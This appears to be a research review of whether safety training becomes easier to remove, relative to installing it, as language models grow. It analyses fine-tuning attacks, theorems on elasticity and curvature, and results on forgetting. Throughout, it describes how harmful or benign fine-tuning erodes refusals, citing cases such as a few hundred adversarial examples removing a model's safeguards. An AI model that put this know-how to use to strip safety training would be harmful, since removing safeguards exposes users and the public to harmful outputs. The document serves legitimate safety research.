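# Do larger language models lose safety training more easily than they acquire it?

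## What the question asks and how it could be measured

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across a large body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text a user gives it, harmful or not. Safety training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends in other ways. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that researchers generally measure safety by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Some newer tests also count an answer as safe if it explains the danger and withholds the harmful details.

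Safety training is rarely the last training a model gets. For example, a company that wants a model to solve school mathematics problems will often fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a comparatively small dataset of their own. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal, sometimes badly, even when nobody intends it to.

Larger models usually learn more from each training example, so both safety training and undoing it should take fewer examples as models grow. If both numbers fall by the same factor, their ratio stays the same. The hypothesis is that the number needed to undo safety training falls by a larger factor, so that safety becomes easier to remove relative to the effort of instilling it.

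### Fast learning and fast forgetting

The suspicion that a system that learns quickly can also be overwritten quickly is older than language models. Stephen Grossberg, who has built mathematical models of the brain since the 1950s, named this the stability-plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is how readily a system's behaviour changes with new training, and stability is how well earlier learning survives that training. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, asked: "How are stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos achieved?" In one of his examples, an adult's sense of where to reach for a seen object seems fixed, yet it adapts rapidly once the person puts on prisms that invert the view. A single cell cannot tell which signals bear on success or failure. Grossberg therefore asked what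 prevents the memory behind reaching from changing just as fast in response to every other signal that passes through, including irrelevant ones.

An ordinary artificial network has the same difficulty. For each new example, the training procedure calculates the small change to each parameter that would reduce the error on that example, without considering earlier examples. If a parameter that supports refusal also affects the answer to an algebra problem, training on algebra will change it. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

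Grossberg's own remedy, adaptive resonance theory, dates from 1976. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* (Grossberg, 2020) describes how the network compares each incoming pattern with an expectation formed from past learning, and learns when the match is good enough. If a pattern is too novel for any existing category, the network creates a new category and leaves the old ones unchanged. Standard language models have no such mechanism, and *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (Grossberg, 2025) argues that the deep learning methods behind them can still forget catastrophically. Grossberg is arguing for a rival design there, but *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025), which studies conventional networks, also treats plasticity and stability as inherently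 conflicting.

The dilemma supports the hypothesis less than it may seem to. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, a later paper, poses the question of how brains can learn quickly without having to forget useful memories "just as quickly". Taken at face value, this predicts that a model that learns four times faster also forgets four times faster, so the balance between learning and forgetting stays the same. The hypothesis therefore needs another factor that shifts the balance toward forgetting.

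### Why larger models should learn from fewer examples

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from each training example. The classic evidence that it rises with model size is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on text from the web. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Larger models reached any given loss with less data, and sample efficiency improved almost a hundredfold between the smallest model and a very large one.

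Their fitted equation shows how this works. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of data, the loss is roughly

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where $N_c$, $D_c$ and the two exponents are constants that they estimated from the training runs. The first term in the brackets reflects the limits of the model's size and the second the limits of its data. Solving for $D$ gives the data needed to reach a chosen loss:

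$$D = \frac{D_c}{L^{1/\alpha_D} - (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}}$$

As $N$ grows, the subtracted term shrinks, so the model needs less data. With the constants from their summary, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 1.1 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3, and a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 0.56 billion. Even a much larger model would still need at least about 0.51 billion tokens to reach that loss.

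Later work revised Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to allocate computing power. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), training a slightly smaller model on more data than they recommended is often more efficient. Their point about sample efficiency is separate, and textbook treatments such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still present it in its original form.

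That finding is about pretraining, however, whereas safety training applies hundreds or thousands of examples of one behaviour to a network that has already learned a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that their equation fitted poorly for their smallest datasets. The scaling laws therefore give reason to expect that a larger model will need fewer examples to learn refusal, but we cannot use them to predict how many fewer.

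### Three costs and an invented example

For a model of a given size, the installation count is the number of examples needed to raise a safety behaviour to a stated level. The removal count is the number of later examples needed to lower it to a stated level. Dividing the installation count by the removal count gives a ratio for that model size. A ratio above 1 means that removal takes fewer examples than installation.

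The numbers in this table are invented. They show a small model and two possible outcomes for a larger one.

| Invented case | Examples to install refusal | Examples to remove it | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Larger model, equal speed-up | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Larger model, removal speeds up more | 500 | 20 | 25 |

The small model needs 2,000 examples to acquire refusal and 200 to lose it, a ratio of 10. Suppose the larger model needs 500 and 50. Both processes are four times faster, so the ratio is still 10. Measuring removal alone would make the larger model's safety training look more fragile, even though the developer can also reinstall it with a quarter as many examples. The results support the hypothesis only if the ratio rises, as it would if the larger model lost refusal after 20 examples. Removal would then be ten times faster and installation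 only four times faster, giving a ratio of 25.

If increasing a model's size cuts the training needed to install safety behavior by a factor of $a$ and the training needed to remove it by a factor of $b$, it multiplies the ratio of the first to the second by $b/a$. The hypothesis is that $b$ is greater than $a$.

Two claims are easily confused here. The first is that safety takes less training to remove from a given model than to install, and every row of the table fits it. The second is that this gap widens as models grow. An experiment on a single model can test only the first. Measuring removal alone at several sizes can't test the second, because $a$ is then unknown. If the larger model had needed only 250 examples to install refusal and 50 to remove it, the ratio would have dropped to 5. Safety would then take fewer examples to remove than in the small model, but more relative to the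 number needed to install it.

It still matters if safeguards are easy to remove, because someone who wants to strip them from a model does not care how much effort they took to install. The ratio of removal effort to installation effort shows only whether the developer's position worsens with scale.

### Data that opposes safety and data that has nothing to do with it

Later training can erode refusal by two routes, and they put different properties of the model to the test.

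Harmful fine-tuning directly opposes safety training because the dataset includes compliant answers to harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 340 adversarial examples were enough to remove the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4. The amount of harmful fine-tuning needed to remove refusals measures how quickly a model learns to comply. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and that alone predicts that they will need less of it.

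Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, and refusal weakens as a side effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 benign examples severely degraded safety. The drop in refusal measures stability. Sample efficiency alone does not determine how much refusal a model loses per example. A sample-efficient model might lose more because each example changes it more, or less if it can fit the new task with changes that leave refusal alone.

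The damage also depends on how much the new data differs from what the model would have produced anyway. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small model from Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, on two general question-and-answer datasets, then repeated the training with the same questions and the model's own answers. Training on its own answers did far less damage. They took this as evidence that most of the loss comes from the new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning itself. The same 200 examples may therefore affect two models differently, because they may be familiar to one and new to the other, and that familiarity could easily vary with model size.

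Any report of the ratio between the training needed to install safety behavior and the training needed to remove it should therefore describe the data used for removal. Opposing data gives the cleaner comparison because installation and removal are then the same kind of learning in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on unrelated data is closer to what most users do.

### What any such count depends on

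Even with the data fixed, the number of examples depends on the experimenter's choices, most obviously the threshold. If installation is measured by the number of examples needed to raise refusal from 5% to 95%, and removal by the number needed to lower it from 95% to 50%, removal will seem easier simply because it requires a smaller change. Using the same two levels in both directions avoids this problem. The choice of levels still matters, though, because refusal may fall steeply at first and then level off, and the shape of that forgetting curve may vary with model size.

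Models also differ in how safe they are to begin with. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same harmful requests before any fine-tuning. The attack success rate, the share of requests that a model answers, was 9.5% for Qwen2.5, 12.75% for Llama 3 and 65.5% for Mistral. If safety training counted as lost when a model "refuses fewer than half" of harmful requests, Mistral would meet that threshold without any fine-tuning. Graldi and colleagues had the same problem with image classifiers. Absolute drops in accuracy are misleading when networks start at different levels, so they switched to relative drops.

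The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also changes the count. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on seven ordinary tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models and on most tasks. It also generally improved results on the tasks, so users have a reason to choose it.

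The learning rate complicates comparisons across model sizes. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need a smaller learning rate to train stably, and their rule of thumb implies that a model with 1 billion parameters should use roughly a quarter of the rate suited to one with 1 million. Keeping the rate constant may train the larger model too aggressively, while lowering it makes each example change the model less. Since either choice affects the comparison, it is probably best to use the same rule for installing and removing safety training, so that some of the distortion cancels in the ratio.

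The count of training examples also depends on how repeated passes over the dataset, or epochs, are treated. A hundred examples shown five times could count as 100 or as 500. Studies also disagree about what the extra passes do. Fraser and colleagues note that one earlier study found slightly less harm after five passes than after one, while another found that harm generally rose. In their own runs, it rose or stayed high. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, with four models and five datasets, mostly saw harm rise in the first one or two passes and then decline. If refusal can drop below a threshold and climb back, measuring how many examples it takes to remove safety training also requires a rule about whether the first drop counts.

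Finally, the measurements are noisy. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four models repeatedly, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the choice of words). On about 14% of the prompts, the same model switched between refusing and complying often enough to fall below the paper's threshold for consistent behaviour. Fine-tuning adds more randomness. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, models fine-tuned with identical data and settings answered between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Results also depend on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that one fine-tuned Llama model scored as safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. They also found that two automated judges agreed more closely on larger models' answers, so errors in harmfulness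 scores may vary with model size. In the invented example, the conclusion depends on whether the larger model loses refusal after 50 examples or after 20. With a single training run at each size, the seed alone could produce a difference like that.

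## Theoretical reasons why safety might be easier to remove than to install

Two arguments try to explain why models lose safety training so readily. The data-volume argument is that pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, so pretrained behaviour should prevail when later training disturbs the model. The curvature argument is that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions among a network's billions of parameters, and that ordinary fine-tuning can curve into them even if it starts in a different direction. Either could explain why safeguards are fragile in a single model, but neither shows that the ratio of installation examples to removal examples rises as models grow.

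### A language model as a compressor

The data-volume argument comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. If the model gives the next token a probability $p$, an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for that token, which is one bit for a probability of one half and three bits for one in eight. The total over a dataset is the loss that training reduces, so a model has learned a dataset to the extent that it can compress it.

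Ji and colleagues represent all possible responses as a tree to work out what happens when a model learns from several datasets. At each branching, the text continues with one of two tokens, because they shrink the vocabulary to 0 and 1 for simplicity. Each path from the root to an endpoint is one response, and the endpoint carries that response's probability. A model of limited size can capture only the top $d$ layers of the tree. They assume that $d$ increases with the number of parameters, and this is the only place model size appears in their theory.

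Now take three datasets: the pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_1$, the much smaller safety data $\mathcal{D}_2$, and a still smaller dataset $\mathcal{D}_3$ that perturbs the model afterwards. The model learns a pooled tree, in which the probability of each response is an average weighted by the sizes of the datasets:

$$p = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|\,p_1 + |\mathcal{D}_2|\,p_2 + |\mathcal{D}_3|\,p_3}{|\mathcal{D}_1| + |\mathcal{D}_2| + |\mathcal{D}_3|}$$

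With a billion pretraining documents and 10,000 safety examples, the safety data makes up about one part in 100,000 of the pool.

The compression rate of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length. Some datasets are harder to compress than others for any model, so Ji and colleagues subtract $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of endpoints in the dataset's tree. This is the code length for a model that assigns every endpoint the same probability. Ignoring the division by text length, such a model would need 10 bits per response for a dataset with 1,024 endpoints. If the actual model needs 7, the normalized compression rate, where lower is better, is $-3$.

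### The factor of $k$

The theorem concerns what happens to the normalized rates $\gamma_1$ (pretraining data) and $\gamma_2$ (safety data) as the perturbing dataset grows. Write $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ for the size of the pretraining data relative to the safety data, and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ for the relative size of the perturbation. When $k$ is very large and $l$ very small,

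$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". In the main text $\gamma_2$ rises while $\gamma_1$ falls. The model gets worse at the safety data and very slightly better at the pretraining data, and the safety data changes about $k$ times as fast.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a billion pretraining documents and 10,000 safety examples, and a user then fine-tunes it on 100 examples of something else. Here $k$ is 100,000 and $l$ is 0.01. Those 100 examples change the model's fit to the safety data roughly 100,000 times as much as they change its fit to the pretraining data.

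Ji and colleagues compare a model's training datasets to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on both, and each stretches by the force divided by its stiffness. If one is 100 times stiffer and stretches by a millimetre, the other stretches by ten centimetres. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in how well the model compresses each dataset corresponds to stretch, so compression changes more for the small safety dataset than for the larger one. They call this property elasticity.

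A $k$ of 100,000 means that a model forgets its safety data 100,000 times faster than its pretraining data. It does not mean that safety is 100,000 times easier to remove than to install, because the model could still need as many examples to lose refusal as it needed to acquire it.

Ji and colleagues' definition of elasticity comes close to the cost ratio. They call a model elastic if some simple procedure, using a dataset much smaller than the safety dataset, can return it almost to its state before safety training. But the theorem does not show that such a dataset exists. In the pooled tree, a safety example and a perturbing example count equally. Canceling 10,000 refusals would therefore take roughly 10,000 examples with the opposite effect, which would put the cost ratio near 1.

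### Testing the proof

The direction of the effect is less certain than the factor of $k$. Lower normalized rates are meant to be better, but the proof starts with a minus sign in front of the rate, which reverses its meaning. In the appendix's conclusion both rates rise, whereas in the main text one rises and the other falls. Part of the problem is an approximation in the pretraining term that drops a quantity as large as the one it keeps.

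The calculation can be redone without much difficulty. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be the weights that the three datasets put on the same randomly chosen endpoint, scaled so that each averages 1, and let the pretraining weights be independent of the other two. To leading order, the code length of the safety data changes with $l$ at the rate

$$\frac{1}{k}\Big(1 - E[X_2X_3]\;E[1/X_1]\Big)$$

where $E$ stands for an average over endpoints. The rate for the pretraining data is $-1/k$ times this. So the factor of $k$ and the opposite signs in the main text both survive.

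The sign of the expression depends on how the perturbing data relates to the safety data. Ji and colleagues assume that the datasets are independent, in which case $E[X_2X_3]$ is 1. The average of $1/X_1$ is greater than 1 whenever the weights vary, so the expression is negative and the safety data becomes slightly easier to compress. This happens because the pool is nearly a copy of the pretraining data, and adding unrelated data slightly evens out its peaks and gaps. The expression turns positive only if the perturbing data tends to put its weight where the safety data does not, as compliant answers to harmful requests do. The theorem therefore holds in the intended direction for sufficiently opposed data, which is the case of harmful fine-tuning. For unrelated data, the case closest to benign fine-tuning, the same model predicts a tiny improvement.

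The factor $1/k$ in front also matters, because multiplying it by $l$ gives $|\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_1|$. With 100 perturbing examples and a billion pretraining documents, the code length of the safety data changes by something like one part in ten million, and that of the pretraining data by about one part in a trillion. The change for the safety data is 100,000 times larger but still tiny. More pretraining data increases $k$ and makes both changes smaller, but it reduces the change for the pretraining data more.

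These tiny effects are hard to reconcile with the 340 examples that were enough to remove GPT-4's safeguards. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that Ji and colleagues treat training as if the model compressed all the datasets together, so that old data keeps its full weight. But fine-tuning is sequential, and old data affects it only through the parameters that earlier training produced. The procedure does not weigh new examples against the amount of old data, so the latest examples can have far more influence than their share of the data. That makes safety much easier to overwrite than the pooled tree implies, and it also removes the protection that the theorem gives to pretraining. Whether the factor of $k$ would still appear in a sequential version of the theorem is an open question. The spring analogy does not settle it, because a dataset, unlike a spring, stops acting on the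 parameters once training on it ends.

The proof also assumes that the probabilities of endpoints follow the same Pareto distribution in all three datasets. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few endpoints hold a large share of the probability. It is odd to assume the same distribution for web text and a file of refusals, since many refusals begin with the same apology. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory, but it may matter less than they suggest, since the calculation above gives a factor of $k$ without this assumption.

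### What the data-volume argument implies about size

Two models trained on the same data have the same $k$, regardless of their size. The depth $d$ of the tree increases with model size, but it does not appear in the ratio between the two rates of change. Taken literally, then, the theorem gives no reason to expect the larger model's safety data to be at a greater disadvantage.

Larger models usually come with more pretraining data, which would raise $k$ if the safety dataset stayed the same. If larger models also learn refusal from fewer examples, and developers therefore use smaller safety datasets, $k$ would rise further. A higher $k$ would not support the hypothesis, even indirectly, because safety examples and perturbing examples both lose influence as the pool grows. With ten times the pretraining data, each example shifts the pooled tree about a tenth as much, so installation and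 removal get harder together and the ratio of examples they need stays roughly the same.

Accounts of elasticity often claim more than the theorem shows. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) says the framework predicts that more deeply aligned models revert faster, because they have moved further from a stable pretrained state and are subject to a stronger restoring force. A stretched spring does behave this way, but deeper alignment usually means more safety data, which in the theorem means a stiffer spring and a smaller $k$. Faster reversal after deeper alignment may well happen, but it does not follow from the theorem.

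In experiments with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Ji and colleagues report that the larger models declined faster at first, but they do not derive this from the theory. They leave to future work whether elasticity grows with the number of parameters and how it relates to scaling laws.

### A rival account based on how narrow refusals are

A model can return to its old behaviour and still retain some effect of its safety training, which elasticity alone would not predict. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained it on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its rate of safe responses was back at the starting level, and then measured the probability it assigned to the original safe answers. In one run, the average log-probability of the tokens in those answers was $-1.376$ before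 any safety training, or about 25% per token. After full reversal, the per-token probability was about 32% with 128 steps of safety training and about 35% with 1,024 steps. The other two runs gave similar results.

So the behaviour had reverted, but the model had kept a trace of its training, and the trace was stronger after more training. Huang and colleagues regard this as compatible with a pull toward pretraining but not explained by it. They also found that such models relearned safe behaviour faster than they had first learned it. This affects comparisons between installing and removing safety training, because measuring installation on a model that has lost earlier safety training will underestimate how much training it takes.

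Their own theory starts from $S$, the probability that the model gives a safe answer, and asks how one training step changes it. In the simplest version, with answers one token long and no spillover between different tokens, the change is proportional to

$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{-S\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j b_j^2}_{\text{rebound}} + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i a_i p_i - \sum_j b_j p_j}_{\text{driving force}}\Big]$$

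Here $a_i$ is the probability of safe answer $i$ given that the answer is safe, $b_j$ is the corresponding probability for unsafe answer $j$, and $p$ is the distribution of the new training data. The driving force is how strongly the new data pushes the model toward safe or unsafe answers. The rebound depends only on the current model, and it grows when the model concentrates its probability on a few answers.

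Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with one of two equally likely words, while its unsafe answers are spread evenly over 100. The squared probabilities sum to 0.5 within the refusals and 0.01 within the unsafe answers, so the rebound is $-0.45 + 0.001 \approx -0.45$. If the refusals were spread evenly over ten words, it would be about $-0.09$, a fifth as strong. When the training data is unrelated to safety, the driving force is small and the rebound lowers the refusal rate. If the new data matches the model's own answers exactly, the two forces cancel. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers did far less damage than training it on someone else's.

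On this account, safety training is fragile if it teaches a narrow set of stock refusals, regardless of how much pretraining data was used. Unsafe training can be fragile too. The second term in the rebound also pushes an unsafe model back toward safety, and Huang and colleagues found that models trained to give bad advice recovered after a few steps of benign training. If that symmetry held generally, models that lose safety training easily would also acquire it easily.

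Their formula does not explicitly include model size. In the full version, size would act through the kernel, a term that measures how much training on one text changes the model's predictions on another. They assume that the relative pattern of these influences stays roughly constant during fine-tuning, and they say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale. The theory also does not address how the kernel differs between a model with 2 billion parameters and one with 200 billion.

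### If fine-tuning moved at random

The curvature argument looks at the parameters themselves. Think of a network's $n$ parameters as coordinates, so that each possible model is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions and fine-tuning traces a path through it. After safety training the model sits at a point $\theta^*$. Moving it a short distance $\Delta\theta$ changes the probabilities it gives to safe answers. A common measure of such a change is the KL divergence, which describes how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. For small moves it is approximately

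$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the parameters. Along a direction with sensitivity 100, a step of 0.1 does damage of $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. Along a direction with sensitivity 0.001, the same step does damage of 0.000005. Direction matters far more than distance.

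Suppose safe behaviour depends strongly on only $d$ of the $n$ directions. If fine-tuning moved the model in a random direction, about $d/n$ of the move's squared length would fall within those $d$ directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions, that share is one part in a million for a model with 1 billion parameters and one part in 100 million for a model with 100 billion. The expected damage from a random move of length $\eta$ is $\eta^2/(2n)$ times the sum of the sensitivities over all directions, so it also falls by a factor of 100 if that sum stays fixed.

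Contrary to the hypothesis, this flat model predicts that larger models should keep their safety training better, because fine-tuning has more directions to move in that don't affect it. The prediction assumes that the sensitivities, the length of the move and $d$ stay constant as the network grows. If the number of sensitive directions grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the share would stay the same.

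The flat model describes fine-tuning poorly, as the damage from as few as 100 benign examples suggests. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the new task's loss fastest, and that direction may well involve parameters that also support refusal. The flat model also treats the landscape as fixed, but both the gradient and the sensitive directions change as the parameters change. Checking that the first fine-tuning step avoids the sensitive directions therefore doesn't guarantee that later steps will.

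### How curvature steers training into refusal

The Alignment Instability Condition describes when a path that begins safely will turn toward the sensitive directions. In what follows, $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting point, $\nabla g$ is the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the model's parameters change, and $P$ is the projection onto the $d$ sensitive directions, which keeps only the part of a move that lies within them. The condition has three parts.

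1. Sensitivity is concentrated. Each of the top $d$ directions has a sensitivity of at least $\lambda$, and the sensitivities of all the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions: $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. The path bends toward them. The quantity $\nabla g\,g$ gives the path's acceleration, and its component in the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least $\gamma$: $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\| \ge \gamma$.

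A network with two parameters shows how these fit together. Let $x$ affect only the new task and $y$ affect refusal, and suppose moving $y$ away from 0 does damage of $\tfrac12 y^2$. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x - xy$. At the start, $x = y = 0$ and the loss falls only in the $x$ direction, so the first step does not affect refusal. But once training has made $x$ positive, the term $-xy$ means that raising $y$ also reduces the loss, so training begins to raise $y$ and damage refusal. After a short time $t$, $x$ has reached about $t$ and $y$ about $t^2/2$.

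The general proof does the same with more parameters. If training follows the gradient continuously, the position after time $t$ is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3)$$

By the second part of the condition, the term in $t$ has almost no component in the sensitive directions. By the third part, the term in $t^2$ has one. Drift into the sensitive directions, weighted by sensitivity, is therefore at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. Damage is half the square of that drift, which gives a lower bound of roughly

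$$\frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the bound by $2^4$, or 16. In the two-parameter network, where $\gamma$ is 1, the damage is about 0.0000125 at $t = 0.1$, 0.0002 at $t = 0.2$ and 0.0032 at $t = 0.4$. Someone who checked the model only at $t = 0.1$ would see almost no damage. This could explain why safety might seem to hold for a while and then collapse, since a smooth fourth-power curve looks like a sudden failure if the early part is too small to measure. Experiments are needed to test whether measured curves follow that shape.

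### Where the fourth-power bound holds

The bound holds only over a short interval of training, which has a lower end as well as an upper one. The upper end exists because the expansion above ignores terms in $t^3$ and higher. The proof establishes that some interval exists but does not calculate its length for any real model, so we don't know whether it covers ten steps or a thousand. The lower end comes from the small overlap that the second part of the condition allows. The guaranteed drift is $\gamma t^2/2$ minus a term proportional to $\varepsilon t$, and for very small $t$ the subtracted term is larger. If $\gamma$ were 1 and that term were $0.001t$, the bound would guarantee nothing before $t = 0.002$, although the model could already be losing refusal by then.

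The proof has a more serious gap at its last step. The approximation of damage by $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$ has an error that can grow with the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows in proportion to $t$. The proof therefore gives a term in $t^4$ minus an error in $t^3$. For small $t$, the cubic term is larger than the quartic one. At $t = 0.01$, for example, $t^3$ is a hundred times $t^4$. The fourth-power bound follows only if the cubic error is zero or very small. It is zero in the two-parameter example because the damage there is exactly quadratic. The three parts of the condition do not guarantee this in general, though a further assumption might.

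The proof also makes more ordinary assumptions. It treats training as a continuous flow along the gradient, with $t$ roughly equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, whereas developers usually train with optimizers that rescale each parameter's step. It assumes that the safety-trained model already matches the ideal safe behaviour, though a weaker local condition is enough. If the sensitive directions rotate as the model moves, the bound holds only when the bending toward them outweighs the rotation. Damage here means a change in the probabilities of safe answers, which can differ from a change in the refusal rate because a model can assign much lower probability to its refusals before it starts to comply, or merely change how it words them.

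The coupling $\gamma$ is the most important of the condition's three parts and the hardest to check. Measuring it requires second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which currently take too much compute to calculate for models with billions of parameters. The theorem shows that damage follows if the coupling is strong enough, but how often fine-tuning meets the condition is an empirical question.

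The fourth-power law does not apply to harmful fine-tuning, which pushes directly against refusal, so its gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the first step. Drift then grows in proportion to $t$ and damage in proportion to $t^2$, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 4. Damage initially grows faster than in the benign case because $t^2$ is much larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. Safety training also pushes directly on the behaviour it is meant to change. If both installation and harmful removal move the model in proportion to $t$, there is no general geometric reason for one to need fewer examples than the other.

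### What a prediction about size would require

Unlike the flat model, the fourth-power bound does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters. Size could still matter through $\gamma$, in either direction. A larger network might share more machinery between tasks, which would strengthen the coupling, or it might have enough room to keep the tasks separate, which would weaken it. If the acceleration pointed in a random direction, its component in a fixed number of sensitive directions would shrink as the network grew, for the same reason as in the flat model, and larger models would again be safer.

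Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, shows what a theory with an explicit place for size might look like. For each category of risk $r$, Canale models the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target as

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

where $N$ stands for the model's capability and the exponent $\alpha_r$ is something to measure. If the available budget grows in proportion to $N$, an exponent below 1 means that safety gets easier to afford and an exponent above 1 means that it gets harder. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent for stated dispositions was 0.48, which would mean that a tenfold increase in $N$ raises the effort about threefold. This measures the effort of keeping a model safe and not how easily later training undoes it, so it cannot give the cost ratio. But the form is useful.

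Suppose the number of examples needed to install refusal falls with model size as $N^{-p}$ and the number needed to remove it falls as $N^{-q}$. The ratio of the first number to the second then changes as $N^{q-p}$, and the hypothesis is that $q$ is greater than $p$. If $p$ were 0.3 and $q$ were 0.5, a model ten times larger would have a ratio about 1.6 times as high.

The data-volume theorem gives neither exponent, because its $k$ depends on the datasets and not on the number of parameters. The curvature argument could give a rough value of $q$ for benign fine-tuning if we knew how $\gamma$ changed with model size. Setting the damage $\gamma^2t^4/8$ equal to a fixed threshold makes the time to reach it proportional to $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, so halving the training needed would require a coupling four times as strong. Converting that time into a number of examples would also require accounting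 for the lower learning rates that larger models tend to use. The curvature argument can't give $p$, because it starts with a model that is already safe. So neither theorem shows that safety becomes easier to remove, relative to installing it, as models grow. The flat model, the only one of these arguments with the number of parameters in its formula, suggests the opposite.

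## Whether larger models forget less in general

Many experiments unrelated to safety have measured how forgetting changes with model size, and most found that larger models forget less. If faster learning led to faster forgetting, larger models would lose earlier learning faster, because they learn new things faster. In several of these experiments, though, the larger models also trained at a lower learning rate or learned a different amount, and an experiment that compared models that had learned the same amount found that the larger ones did not forget less.

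### Forgetting curves

A forgetting curve plots how much earlier learning remains against the amount of later training. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) measured such curves for language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first among the possible next tokens. Partway through training on Wikipedia articles, they trained the model once on a held-out batch of text, then went back to the usual data. The memorized share of the batch fell quickly at first, then more and more slowly, toward a floor they call the forgetting baseline.

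The floor was higher in larger models, which also needed fewer passes over the training data to memorize 90% of it. Larger models therefore appeared both to learn faster and to forget less.

But the floor reflects both what a model remembers from the batch and how well it predicts text in general. The held-out batch came from the same source as the rest of the training text, and a larger model would predict more of its tokens correctly even if it had never trained on them. Subtracting the score of an equally large model that never trained on the batch would separate the two effects. The learning rate also fell with size, from 0.0006 for the smallest model to 0.0001 for the largest. Tirumala and colleagues trained some of the sizes at matching learning rates and found that the larger models still memorized faster, but did not repeat this check for forgetting.

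How much a model appears to forget also depends on the measure. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the share of memorized tokens levelled off while the loss on the same batch kept rising, so the model's confidence in its correct answers was still falling. A steady refusal rate could hide the same kind of decline.

The result was weaker for image classifiers. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) compared four sizes of ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, and found little difference in how quickly they forgot examples of medium difficulty. On hard examples, only the largest network forgot more slowly.

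### Pretraining and width

Larger size seems to reduce forgetting most when the network has had broad pretraining. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022), Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer trained image and language networks on one task after another. Large pretrained networks forgot significantly less than networks trained from scratch, and their resistance grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Scale did not help the networks trained from scratch. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports the explanation Ramasesh and colleagues suggested, that larger pretrained networks represent different inputs in more nearly perpendicular directions. Training on one task would then disturb the others less.

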